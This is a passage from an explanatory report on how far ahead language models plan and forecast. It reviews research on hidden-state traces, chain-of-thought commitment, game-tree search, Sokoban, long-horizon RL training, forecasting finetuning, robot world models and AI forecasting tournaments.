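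The trend with size is clear within the Qwen-3 family, but nobody has published transcoders for much larger open models. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a whole line in the earlier experiment, so the Qwen-3 result is a poor guide to the largest models.

### How quickly the trace fades

Tracing features takes a lot of manual work, so other groups have looked for statistical links between a model's early hidden states and its later output. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

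I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose the hidden states for a prompt fall into two equally common types, and so do the hidden states for a later word. If the types always match, the mutual information is one bit, because the first type determines the second. If they match 80% of the time, it is 0.28 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

Real hidden states contain too many numbers to count matches directly, so Ustaomeroglu's group trained another network to sort the states into a limited number of codes. They then counted how often each code for the prompt occurred with each code for the state behind a later token. The sorting discards information, so the absolute values mean little, but comparisons within one experiment show how quickly the link between the prompt and later states weakens.

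The researchers trained their own small models on different kinds of text. One kind followed an artificial grammar in which nearby words largely determine one another. On this text, the link between the prompt and the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. Another kind listed the connections in a network of numbered points, in random order, and asked for a path through it. On this task, the link stayed strong along the whole path. In the shorter version of the task, the prompt's code contained more information about the second point on the route than about the first.

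A person might also solve such a puzzle by working back from the goal. But the second point on the short route is next to the goal, so a model can narrow it down by looking for connections that include the goal. The finding may therefore reflect an easy lookup rather than a plan for the whole route.

The same experiment tested whether the models retain information about alternative routes. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no points with them. On the short puzzles, the prompt's code carried six to eight times as much information about the correct route the model did not take as about the decoy. On the longer puzzles, the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.9. A planner that compares several actions needs such information, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only whether it was present. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, they would also have to show that the models use it.

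Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that the trace of upcoming text in a model's hidden states also depends on whose text the model is continuing. They asked two models with 7 and 8 billion weights to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another, sixty times. A statistical fit to the hidden states could predict the next few guesses, but its accuracy dropped steeply for guesses further ahead. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, its accuracy improved as the list of the model's own guesses grew. By the end of the list, the fit explained nearly 80% of the variation in later guesses for the Llama model and almost all of it for the Qwen model.

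Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model keeps revising its plan until it has written enough text of its own. In a second experiment, they showed the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for more. When the curve's mean was 10, the Llama model's first number averaged about −2, compared with about 9 when the model had generated the 64 numbers itself. The Qwen model showed no such clear difference.

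Repetition could explain the rise in predictability more simply. The models always wrote their most probable guess, so a list can settle into a repeating pattern that a fit could predict as easily as 0, 2, 4, 6. The results also call for caution because each fit used thousands of hidden-state numbers but only 69 lists.

### How much of a chain of thought a model fixes in advance

Models now do most of their difficult work in a chain of thought. If the hidden states already held the answer when the chain began, the written reasoning would describe a calculation the model had already finished. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this by training a small add-on network to predict the coming tokens, the length of the chain and the final answer from each hidden state. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the test tasks to make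 its reasoning short and decisive.

One of their twelve tasks asks whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a string. The smaller model goes through the string in its chain of thought, keeping count. With one digit left, the add-on gave the right answer a probability of 51%, which is about chance. After the last digit, it gave 97%. For Qwen3-32B, the probability rose from 51% to 94%.

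Counting is an unusually hard case because the tally so far doesn't indicate whether the final number will be odd or even. But the whole string is in the prompt, so a network that could count without writing out the steps would have had the answer before it started writing. These models evidently needed the written steps. Similarly, in a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer became readable only after the written steps had traced a complete path.

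On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the add-on could often read a likely answer from the first few tokens. This early answer was less accurate than the one Qwen3-32B gives when told to reply without reasoning, and much less accurate than the one it gives after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a vague impression rather than the result of a plan. Their add-on may have missed some of the information in the hidden states, so these figures are a lower limit.

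Even a vague early signal could identify some questions that didn't need reasoning. When Xu's group let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the signal passed a confidence threshold, the model did so on 16% of the commonsense questions and none of the counting ones, and its average accuracy hardly changed.

The add-on could predict the upcoming text itself at most a short way ahead. For the smaller model, the correct token was among the add-on's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined, except in tasks with a rigid pattern. The add-on could seldom predict how long the reasoning would be, except in tasks such as counting, where longer questions take longer to answer.

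Xu's group also found that a few weak points largely determine whether a chain of thought can be trusted. Qwen3-32B's chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens, but the model's certainty on its 100 least certain tokens predicted whether the final answer was right better than its average certainty over the whole chain. Using only those tokens raised the prediction score from 0.72 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This counts against LeCun's assumption that every token carries the same small chance of a fatal error, because a few tokens seem to carry most of the risk.

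### Search trees in written reasoning

A chess player who thinks "if I go there, she takes my bishop, and then I lose the rook" is searching a tree of possible futures. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure such trees in models' written reasoning and examines whether they affect the moves the models make.

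Chen's group chose a game that is less common online than chess, so that models could rely less on memory. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The group had 27 models play 1,404 games, but could study only the 14 models whose full reasoning is available, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries. That left 9,696 pieces of reasoning to analyse.

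GPT-5 read each piece and listed every move explicitly considered in it. Suppose a model considers the square in row 2, column 4, mentions two possible replies by the opponent, and then mentions another square without going further. The resulting tree has one branch that is two plies deep (a ply is a single move by one player) and another that is one ply deep. Chen's group compared a sample of these trees with trees that people had made by hand and found that they matched closely.

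The deepest line that a model considered on a typical turn ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies across models and averaged 1.8. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 plies for human players of the same game. The comparison is rough because researchers inferred the human depth from players' moves rather than observing it directly.

Models with bigger trees won more games. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B also won more when Chen's group set it to reason for longer and changed nothing else. The advantage seemed to come from considering more first moves. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves, depth made no measurable difference to win rate, although with so few models they could easily have missed a small effect.

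They then tested whether the deeper parts of a tree influenced the choice of move. They built a formula that scores a board by counting each side's threats, such as three pieces in a row with an open fourth square. A player's choice can depend on how far ahead she applies this score. Suppose move A leads to a board worth 5, but the opponent's best reply lowers it to −3. Move B leads to a board worth 2, and the best reply lowers it to 1. A player who scores only the board after her own move will choose A, while one who considers the reply will choose B.

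Players in between can be described by a weight γ (gamma) on the deeper part of the tree:

Value of a move = (1 − γ) × score of the board after the move + γ × score after the opponent's best reply

Here A is worth 5 − 8γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so a player switches from A to B once γ exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43). With longer lines of play, the same rule applies at each level of the tree.

Chen's group fitted this formula to the moves of the thirteen models it could fit. Gamma was close to zero for all of them. On turns where exactly one of the two rules predicted the model's move, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. By contrast, a rule that searches the tree predicts human players' moves better than a short-sighted one.

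Chen's group also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again, because the deeper reasoning could have influenced their choices despite the good fit. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced these figures to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper look-ahead as well lowered them by at most about two more percentage points. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move almost never changed the choice.

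The restored paragraphs may contain some conclusions that the model reached by looking further ahead. A model that has followed a line of play for three moves could write its conclusion next to the first move, where it would remain after the rest of the line was deleted. The scoring formula also includes a little foresight, since an open row of three signals a threat on the next move. Models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often.

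A model can have good reason to ignore its own look-ahead. If it often misplaces a piece by the third imagined move, its evaluation of that position is unreliable, and it will do better by evaluating the position after the first move. Chen's group raise this possibility. If it is correct, the models search shallowly because they predict poorly, and their effective depth should grow as they make fewer mistakes per move. The group's data can't distinguish this explanation from an inability to pass values back up the search tree.

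### A corridor with one box

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, solved only 10 to 12% of the puzzles that Valmeekam and colleagues gave it. It solved about 43% when they paired it with a conventional planning program.

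Ordinary Sokoban puzzles are difficult in several ways. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed every difficulty except length. Each puzzle is a single corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the only sensible solution is to keep walking in the same direction. Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2025 and since superseded, on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, with 32 attempts per model at each length.

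The models did well on short corridors, got rapidly worse on medium ones and failed almost completely on long ones. Monti's group says the models begin to struggle at 25 to 30 moves and describes this as a possible fundamental limit on how far ahead such models can plan, but the group's evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

A solution of "right, right, right" is wrong only if it has the wrong number of steps. To get the number right, a model must count a long row of identical characters in the text map. A small chance of losing count at each square would produce the steep decline the researchers observed, and they name counting as the main cause. They also marked an answer as correct only if it matched the solution exactly, so a model that stopped one square short got no credit.

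They then gave GPT-5-mini a planning program that could work out the moves, so the model only had to describe the puzzle in a formal language. Performance still declined, but more smoothly. Only 7 of the 320 runs produced a description that the program could not read. In most of the other failures, the model gave a valid description of a different corridor, often one of the wrong length. It also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although the solution is just as simple. A program that plans perfectly should have made up for an inability to plan 30 moves ahead, so the model's main problem must have been reading the map.

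### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

The corridor experiment shows how easily a test of planning can end up measuring something else. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* distinguishes planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. A model fails at planning if it chooses the wrong flight because its plan left out checking the baggage allowance. It fails at execution if it checks the allowance on forty flights and copies one of them down wrongly.

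In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models fail at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles get long enough, and suggested that the models' apparent thinking was partly an illusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues in reply that the models must have known the right method, because they followed it for many steps before going wrong. To test execution separately, the paper uses a task that doesn't require the model to plan or to recall anything from training.

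The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 25 and "chair" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 25 to −15. All but the smallest models did a single step almost perfectly.

The models did much worse over many turns. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a law.

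Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To check whether the models' own mistakes caused more mistakes, the researchers put a chosen share of wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors made them less accurate too. This makes sense because the models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them.

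Models that reason before each answer don't seem to share this weakness, which is odd because people usually get better at a dull task with practice. In their reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their training rewards right answers instead of likely text. They also seemed to work out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Removing the old turns from the prompt helped the other models too. The same researchers report that past errors also lead to further errors in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website.

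In another experiment, the models received all the words at once and had to give the final total. Without written reasoning, none could reliably add more than six numbers, not even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion weights. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could handle more than 100. The table gives the longest list for which each of four leading models of 2025 was right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate per step that this length would imply if the steps were independent.

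| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These numbers are so far above those from the corridor that the two tests can't be measuring the same ability. GPT-5 could add up more than two thousand numbers, while the smaller GPT-5-mini began to fail at pushing a box along thirty squares. Each step in the sum had a distinct word attached to it, whereas the squares in the corridor all looked alike. How many steps ahead a model can go therefore depends on the task and its format.

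Even the figure of 2,176 steps needs to be interpreted carefully, because a model does not have to add numbers in order. It can split a long list into groups, add up each group and combine the results. This shortcut does not work in a game or a negotiation, where each move depends on the position that the last one produced.

### What carries over to real consequences

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the rules, or the model could learn them from its training. The only other actor was an opponent who could only place a piece on an empty square. By contrast, a shop owner who cuts her prices has no list of her rival's possible responses. He may match the cut, open a bakery counter or sell the business.

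Better reasoning extends a prediction much less when the predictor also has to guess how others will respond. Suppose the owner tries to follow a price war move by move, guesses each response correctly 80% of the time, and makes a reasoning error on 1% of the steps. She then gets each step right 79.2% of the time, and her chance of being right about the whole sequence falls to one half after 2.97 steps. Cutting her reasoning errors to 0.01% of steps extends this to only 3.1 steps. With known rules and no responses to guess, the same improvement would take her from 69 steps to nearly 7,000.

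The laboratory results apply best to work with fixed rules, such as keeping accounts or changing a computer program. They do not set an upper limit on how well models can forecast people's reactions, because those forecasts do not always need a long chain of steps in which errors can occur. A business owner, for example, can estimate next month's sales from last month's instead of simulating each customer.

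The four-in-a-row result may matter more for planning than any of the horizons, because it concerns how a model uses its predictions. A model might correctly write that a price cut will start a price war, and still recommend the cut because the first week's sales look good. More accurate forecasts would not improve its decisions. Researchers could check for this by repeating the editing experiment on business advice, deleting the forecast of the price war from the model's reasoning to see whether its recommendation changes.

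## What scale, finetuning and new methods change

Finished models differ in size, training data and style of reasoning, so comparing them can't show which difference lengthened a horizon. Researchers have started to change one of these while keeping the others as constant as they can. They have tried giving models more computation, finetuning them on long tasks or real events, and teaching them to work out what each action will change.

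### More computation

Developers can scale a model up by adding weights, training it for longer, or letting the finished model work for longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found, using running sums, that models with more weights can carry out longer chains of simple steps. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten model versions on 71 longer research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or proving a theorem in a formal language. Each run could last 12 hours, and they recorded the score of the best solution so far at fixed times.

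Their model of progress uses odds, meaning the score divided by what is still missing from a perfect score. A score of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If t₀ is the time of the first check, then:

odds at time t = odds at t₀ × (t/t₀)^κ

Each doubling of the running time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. With κ at 0.4, a model that starts at 30% reaches 36% after one doubling and 43% after two, while one that starts at 90% reaches only 92% after one doubling.

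Zheng's group condensed each model's results on 29 other benchmarks into five numbers, then used those to estimate the starting odds and κ. Each task category has one set of weights for the starting odds and another for the growth, so two models can start level and then separate, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics.

The group fitted these curves to the first 60% of the running time on one benchmark and the first eight of twelve hours on the other, then predicted the remaining scores. The typical error was 2.31 points out of 100, compared with 2.52 when fitting a separate curve to each model and 3.10 when assuming that scores would not change. Knowing a model's other abilities therefore improved the predictions slightly, over a fairly short extrapolation.

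Average scores rose from 38.3 early in the runs to 44.9 at the end, but the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that opportunities to improve were narrowing. Some of the fall comes from how they spaced the checks, because the first interval doubled the running time and the last added only 20 or 25%. If progress depends on the logarithm of time, the last interval should bring less progress than the first even when many improvements are still possible.

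An agent on these tasks can change a program, measure its speed and keep the change only if it helped, so it doesn't have to foresee the result. Higher scores after twelve hours are therefore good evidence that models can use feedback for a long time, but weak evidence that they predict further ahead. The group also built a formula that predicts whether more computation will be worthwhile. In replays of past runs, using the formula to decide when to stop cut the time spent by about a third and lowered the score by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

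### Rewards that arrive after many steps

One way to train models for long tasks is to let them attempt the tasks and reward success. Barak and Edelman argue that the useful signal from this training may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has probability d of leading to a dead end. An attempt then earns the reward with probability (1 − d)^H.

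Many training methods have the model attempt the same task several times, then reinforce what it did in the better attempts. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. The table assumes that 20% of steps lead to a dead end and that the model makes eight attempts per task.

| Steps before the reward | Attempts that succeed | Tasks with at least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 96% |
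| 20 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 8,800 |

A success after 50 steps also leaves the developer with a puzzle, because the reward doesn't indicate which of the 50 actions deserved it.

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, learned from rewards at the end of long games. Barak and Edelman point out that a game allows few legal moves, and that a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. A company can't go back in time and try a different price. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives, as they already do in pretraining.

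Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested the effect of length alone. Their tasks required the same decisions and kind of reasoning, and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish. Longer tasks made training severely unstable, because models rarely found a successful sequence and could not tell which actions had led to success. The researchers then shortened the tasks in two ways, by letting the model take larger actions that bundled several small ones and by splitting the goal into subgoals. This made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained this way also did better on tasks longer than any they had trained on, which the researchers call horizon generalization.

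The study supports Barak and Edelman's claim about long tasks and offers a way around the problem. Bundling 50 actions into ten cuts H from 50 to 10. If each bundle has the same 20% risk of failure as a single action had before, an attempt succeeds 11% of the time. As with the journey from London to Rome, larger steps help only if each one stays reliable, for example because ordinary software carries out the whole bundle. Subgoals also help, by bringing some of the reward forward, but someone must be able to check whether they have been met. That is easy in Sudoku, but a shop owner halfway through a five-year expansion may have no way of knowing how close she is to success.

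Generalization from short tasks to longer ones also has limits. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on worked examples of four-step workflows until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of the eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when given a correct record of the work so far, it chose the right next action only 69% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50% in the sixteen-step ones. Longer workflows also give the model more to keep track of, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

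In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with school mathematics. They chained problems together so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings would set the price of a wallet. Their model, with 3 billion weights, solved 83% of single problems but only 20% of chains of three. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 57% of those chains. Carrying results forward seems to be a separate skill that practice on single problems doesn't teach.

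They taught this skill by training first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, and they rewarded only the final answer.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | After the full ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

Training only on chains of five did not improve performance on long chains, and neither did training only on single problems. Lengthening the chains in stages works because each stage makes the next one easier to learn. For example, after training on chains of up to three, the model already solved 15.6% of chains of four, which gave it many more successes to learn from.

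Starting with short tasks answers Barak and Edelman better than bundling does, because it leaves the long task as it is. Their formula assumes a fixed chance of a dead end at each step, but practice on short tasks lowers that chance before the tasks get long. If it falls from 20% to 2%, a 50-step attempt succeeds 36% of the time instead of once in 70,000. In a theoretical result from Motwani's group, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain under direct training, but much more slowly when training starts with short chains. Their experiment stopped at chains of five problems, and the model still failed on nine out of ten of the longest.

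Developers can also give feedback on every step instead of waiting for the end. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, compared rewards for the final result with a method in which a stronger model grades every token the learner writes. Grading every token worked under a wider range of conditions, including longer tasks and poorer initial training. It requires a teacher that can already do the task, so it is better suited to passing on the ability to do long tasks than to extending that ability to longer ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports a general move towards step-by-step feedback as tasks lengthen. It also notes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with task length.

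Cutting attempts short does not replace these methods. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reported that halving the space for a search agent's working text, from 128,000 tokens to 64,000, reduced the share of runs that ended in a valid answer from 99.9% to 67%. Training on longer records of work can also have a drawback. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents trained on the longest records were the most persistent at recovering from setbacks, but sometimes kept correcting a working script until they broke it.

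All of these remedies require a developer to be able to run the task thousands of times. When the reward for a business strategy comes after five years, the developer will wait five years for the first result, even if the strategy has only a few steps.

### Practising on past events

A forecaster states one probability and gets one score, whether the event is a day away or a decade away. Finetuning for forecasting therefore avoids the problem of long chains, but a forecast still can't be scored until the outcome is known. Developers avoid this wait by choosing a model whose training text ends at a known date and asking it about events since then, whose outcomes they know but the model doesn't. This works only for horizons shorter than the gap between the end of the training text and today, which is usually a year or two.

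*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) was an early demonstration that finetuning can improve forecasts. Two 14-billion-weight models each made two forecasts per question on about 9,400 Polymarket questions, and were then trained to favour the reasoning behind the forecast that came closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the Brier score of Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from 0.221 to 0.200, and that of a small DeepSeek-R1 model from 0.212 to 0.197. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.196.

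The group also trained copies of both models with the rankings randomly shuffled. The DeepSeek copy didn't improve, but the Phi-4 copy improved to 0.214, so about a third of Phi-4's gain didn't come from learning which forecasts were better. Turtel and colleagues suspect that the Phi-4 copy picked up recent facts from the news summaries in the training examples.

Finetuning made the models' predictions more confident. The DeepSeek model's predictions were very close to the truth (a squared error below 0.05) on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and badly wrong (a squared error above 0.5) on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. This change improves the average score, but the less confident version might be better for a planner that must avoid disasters.

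Turtel's group then moved to reinforcement learning on a larger scale. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 110,000 questions. The average of seven of its forecasts scored 0.193, statistically indistinguishable from the score of OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time. The averaged forecasts were also better calibrated than o1's.

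Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained a larger model, the open gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions (Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, 2026). It used the Brier score as the reward but reported a logarithmic score, on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. A forecaster would make the same gain by assigning the true outcome a probability of 69% every time instead of 65%. Predicting the base rate scored 22.3, equivalent to 58%.

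Good information and tools improved the forecasts of Mantic's model more than finetuning did. Before making a forecast, the model received a research report on the question and had tools for building a probability distribution. Without the report and tools, it gained only 3 points from training and never reached the equipped version's starting level.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for developers, reports Brier scores for two newer models before and after RL training. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.200 to 0.171 and GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153, where lower is better and always predicting the base rate scores 0.229. Their skill scores, which measure improvement over that baseline, rose from 13% to 26% for Qwen and from 11% to 33% for GLM.

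Those gains are probably somewhat overstated. The recipe gives the worst possible score to any answer in the wrong format, and 1.4% of GLM's answers had this error before training. Ignoring those answers would put its starting score at about 0.194, so roughly a fifth of its improvement came from learning to use the right format. The test had at most 256 questions, many of them about the same events, and scores fluctuated considerably during training. Qwen's training text may also include some of the outcomes, since its cutoff date is unconfirmed.

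Training on bad questions can also make forecasts worse. *Curating the Future* describes generating questions automatically from daily news. Training on the raw questions worsened forecasts, but training on a carefully filtered set improved them. The resulting model, *OpenForecaster*, has 8 billion weights, and its Brier score roughly matched those of models with over 100 billion.

The same project looked at forecasts for 2025 to 2028. Most of the outcomes were still unknown, so it measured whether the forecasts contradicted one another. *OpenForecaster* reports 15% fewer contradictions overall on one measure and 4% fewer on another. But the model got worse at the simplest check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Contradictions matter to a planner because it has to compare forecasts. If a system gives a 40% chance that sales will rise by at least 5% and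 a 30% chance that they will rise at all, its owner can't sensibly use either number.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a separate model that corrects the forecasts. For each question, they asked GPT-5.1 several related ones, including whether the opposite would happen and vaguer and more specific versions of the question. A finetuned Qwen model then read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and revised the probabilities. Contradictions fell by 82 to 90%, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 gave about 0.142, so extra inference compute could have produced much of the gain in accuracy. Without access to the reasoning, the Qwen model improved the score by less than 3% instead of 9%.

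Finetuning has clearly made forecasts more accurate, but there is little evidence that it has lengthened the prediction horizon. Turtel's group gave its models news from two weeks before each question was settled. The example question in Thinking Machines' recipe is about a football match one day away. A model's average score on such questions can improve a great deal without its forecasts for next year getting any better.

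### Learning what actions change

Finetuning for forecasting rewards a good final probability, however the model arrives at it, but a planner may need to predict the state that each action will produce. Men and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested whether training models directly on this task extends the step horizon. They trained small models from scratch so that pretraining on internet text could not affect the results.

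The models had to make a target item from an inventory, using recipes in three invented domains: alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Some recipes needed the products of others, and the inventory contained useless items as distractions. One model learned to write only the next action. The other first wrote out which recipe applied and what combining the ingredients would produce, and then chose its action.

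On tasks of one to five steps, the action-only model succeeded in 89.5% of attempts and the state-predicting model in 98.9%. The gap grew to 39.3 percentage points at six to eight steps and 45.8 points at nine or more. It was 42.9 points on long tasks when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The action-only model learned faster at first but levelled off at a much lower success rate.

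It is hard to say how much of this came from predicting states, because the better model also wrote more text before each action. This gave it more computation, and the text worked through the recipes needed for the goal. A fair test would give the other model the same number of tokens for a different kind of reasoning. Still, the gap grew, as one would expect if writing down intermediate states prevents errors from accumulating.

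Men and colleagues also found that models trained only on tasks of up to five steps solved none of the tasks with nine or more, even in eight attempts. Models whose training data included all the medium examples and 5% of the available long ones solved 11.5%, rising to 78.5% with half of the long ones. The two groups shortened their tasks differently, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Kim's horizon generalization. Kim's group trained models on complete tasks with fewer, larger steps, whereas Men's used only fragments of the long ones. When examples of poor decisions outnumbered good ones by two to one in the training data, success on medium and long tasks fell almost to zero.

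A robot has to predict states that are much harder to write down. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model rather than a language model. Given camera images and a planned movement, the model predicts a numerical summary of the next image. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. After each movement, it takes a new image and replans.

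The group trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights and measured their error over nine predicted steps. The best error for a given amount of training computation C followed the curve:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation the developer added. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights predicted the errors of the two larger models well. It also indicated that the largest models were already close to E, so further scaling would reduce the error only slightly.

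Lower prediction error led to better control when the robot only had to move straight towards its goal. When it had to reach around an obstacle, bigger models were not reliably better, and one with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained too little on long predictions, since they had predicted from their own output for only two steps during training. The researchers extended this to ten steps for the last phase of training.

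Ten-step training takes more computation per example. Two-step training gave better results for the same total computation up to about 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations), and ten-step training did better above that. Ten-step training also lowered E, the floor that the earlier models had been approaching. Larger models now did consistently better at the obstacle task. No model succeeded at another task, pushing an object to a target, below about 10²² FLOP. The group also raised the image resolution in the same phase, so some of the improvement may come from sharper images.

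If longer practice is responsible, it probably works by teaching the model to correct for its own earlier errors, so errors would grow by a smaller factor at each step. The effects of scale and method can't simply be added together in that case, because small models didn't benefit from the longer practice, and large ones needed it before their size helped much with planning around obstacles.

| Cause | Horizon affected | Size of effect | Range tested |
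|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: longer runs (Zheng and colleagues) | Running time with feedback; not a test of foresight | Average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 | 10 model versions, 71 tasks, runs of up to 12 hours |
| Scale: more training (Zholus and colleagues) | Step horizon of a robot | First successes at pushing an object at about 10²² FLOP | 22 million to 8 billion weights |
| Finetuning: larger steps and subgoals (Kim and colleagues) | Step horizon | More stable training; better results on tasks longer than those practised | Sudoku, Rush Hour, web navigation |
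| Finetuning: ladder of tasks (Motwani and colleagues) | Step horizon | Success on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8% | One to five chained problems, 3 billion weights |
| Finetuning: past events (Turtel and colleagues; Thinking Machines) | Accuracy of forecasts; change in prediction horizon unknown | Brier scores fell by 0.015 to 0.052 | Four models, mostly short-range questions |
| Method: reconciling related forecasts (Yuan and colleagues) | Accuracy and consistency; change in prediction horizon unknown | Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138 | 1,587 questions, one forecasting model |
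| Method: writing out state changes (Men and colleagues) | Step horizon | Success on long tasks rose by 45.8 points per attempt, or 42.9 points with eight attempts | Small models, invented recipes, up to 20 steps |
| Method: practice on ten-step predictions (Zholus and colleagues) | Step horizon of a robot | Lower error for the same computation above about 10²¹ FLOP | Nine-step predictions; image resolution also changed |

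## How well language models forecast real events

Since 2024, organisers of forecasting tournaments have compared language models' forecasts with people's on events that had not happened yet. By mid-2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Almost all of these results concern events less than a year ahead.

### How a live tournament works

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 forecasting questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of the site's best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, and scored everyone once the outcomes were known.

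Testers must use questions that are still unresolved when the model makes its forecasts, because otherwise it may have seen the answers in its training text or found them with a search tool. Testing how well a model forecasts a year ahead therefore takes a year, and by then its developer will probably have replaced it.

### Testing on past events

Many researchers avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting models on past events that the models should know nothing about. Finetuning for forecasting uses the same kind of events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways in which the answers can still leak to the model.

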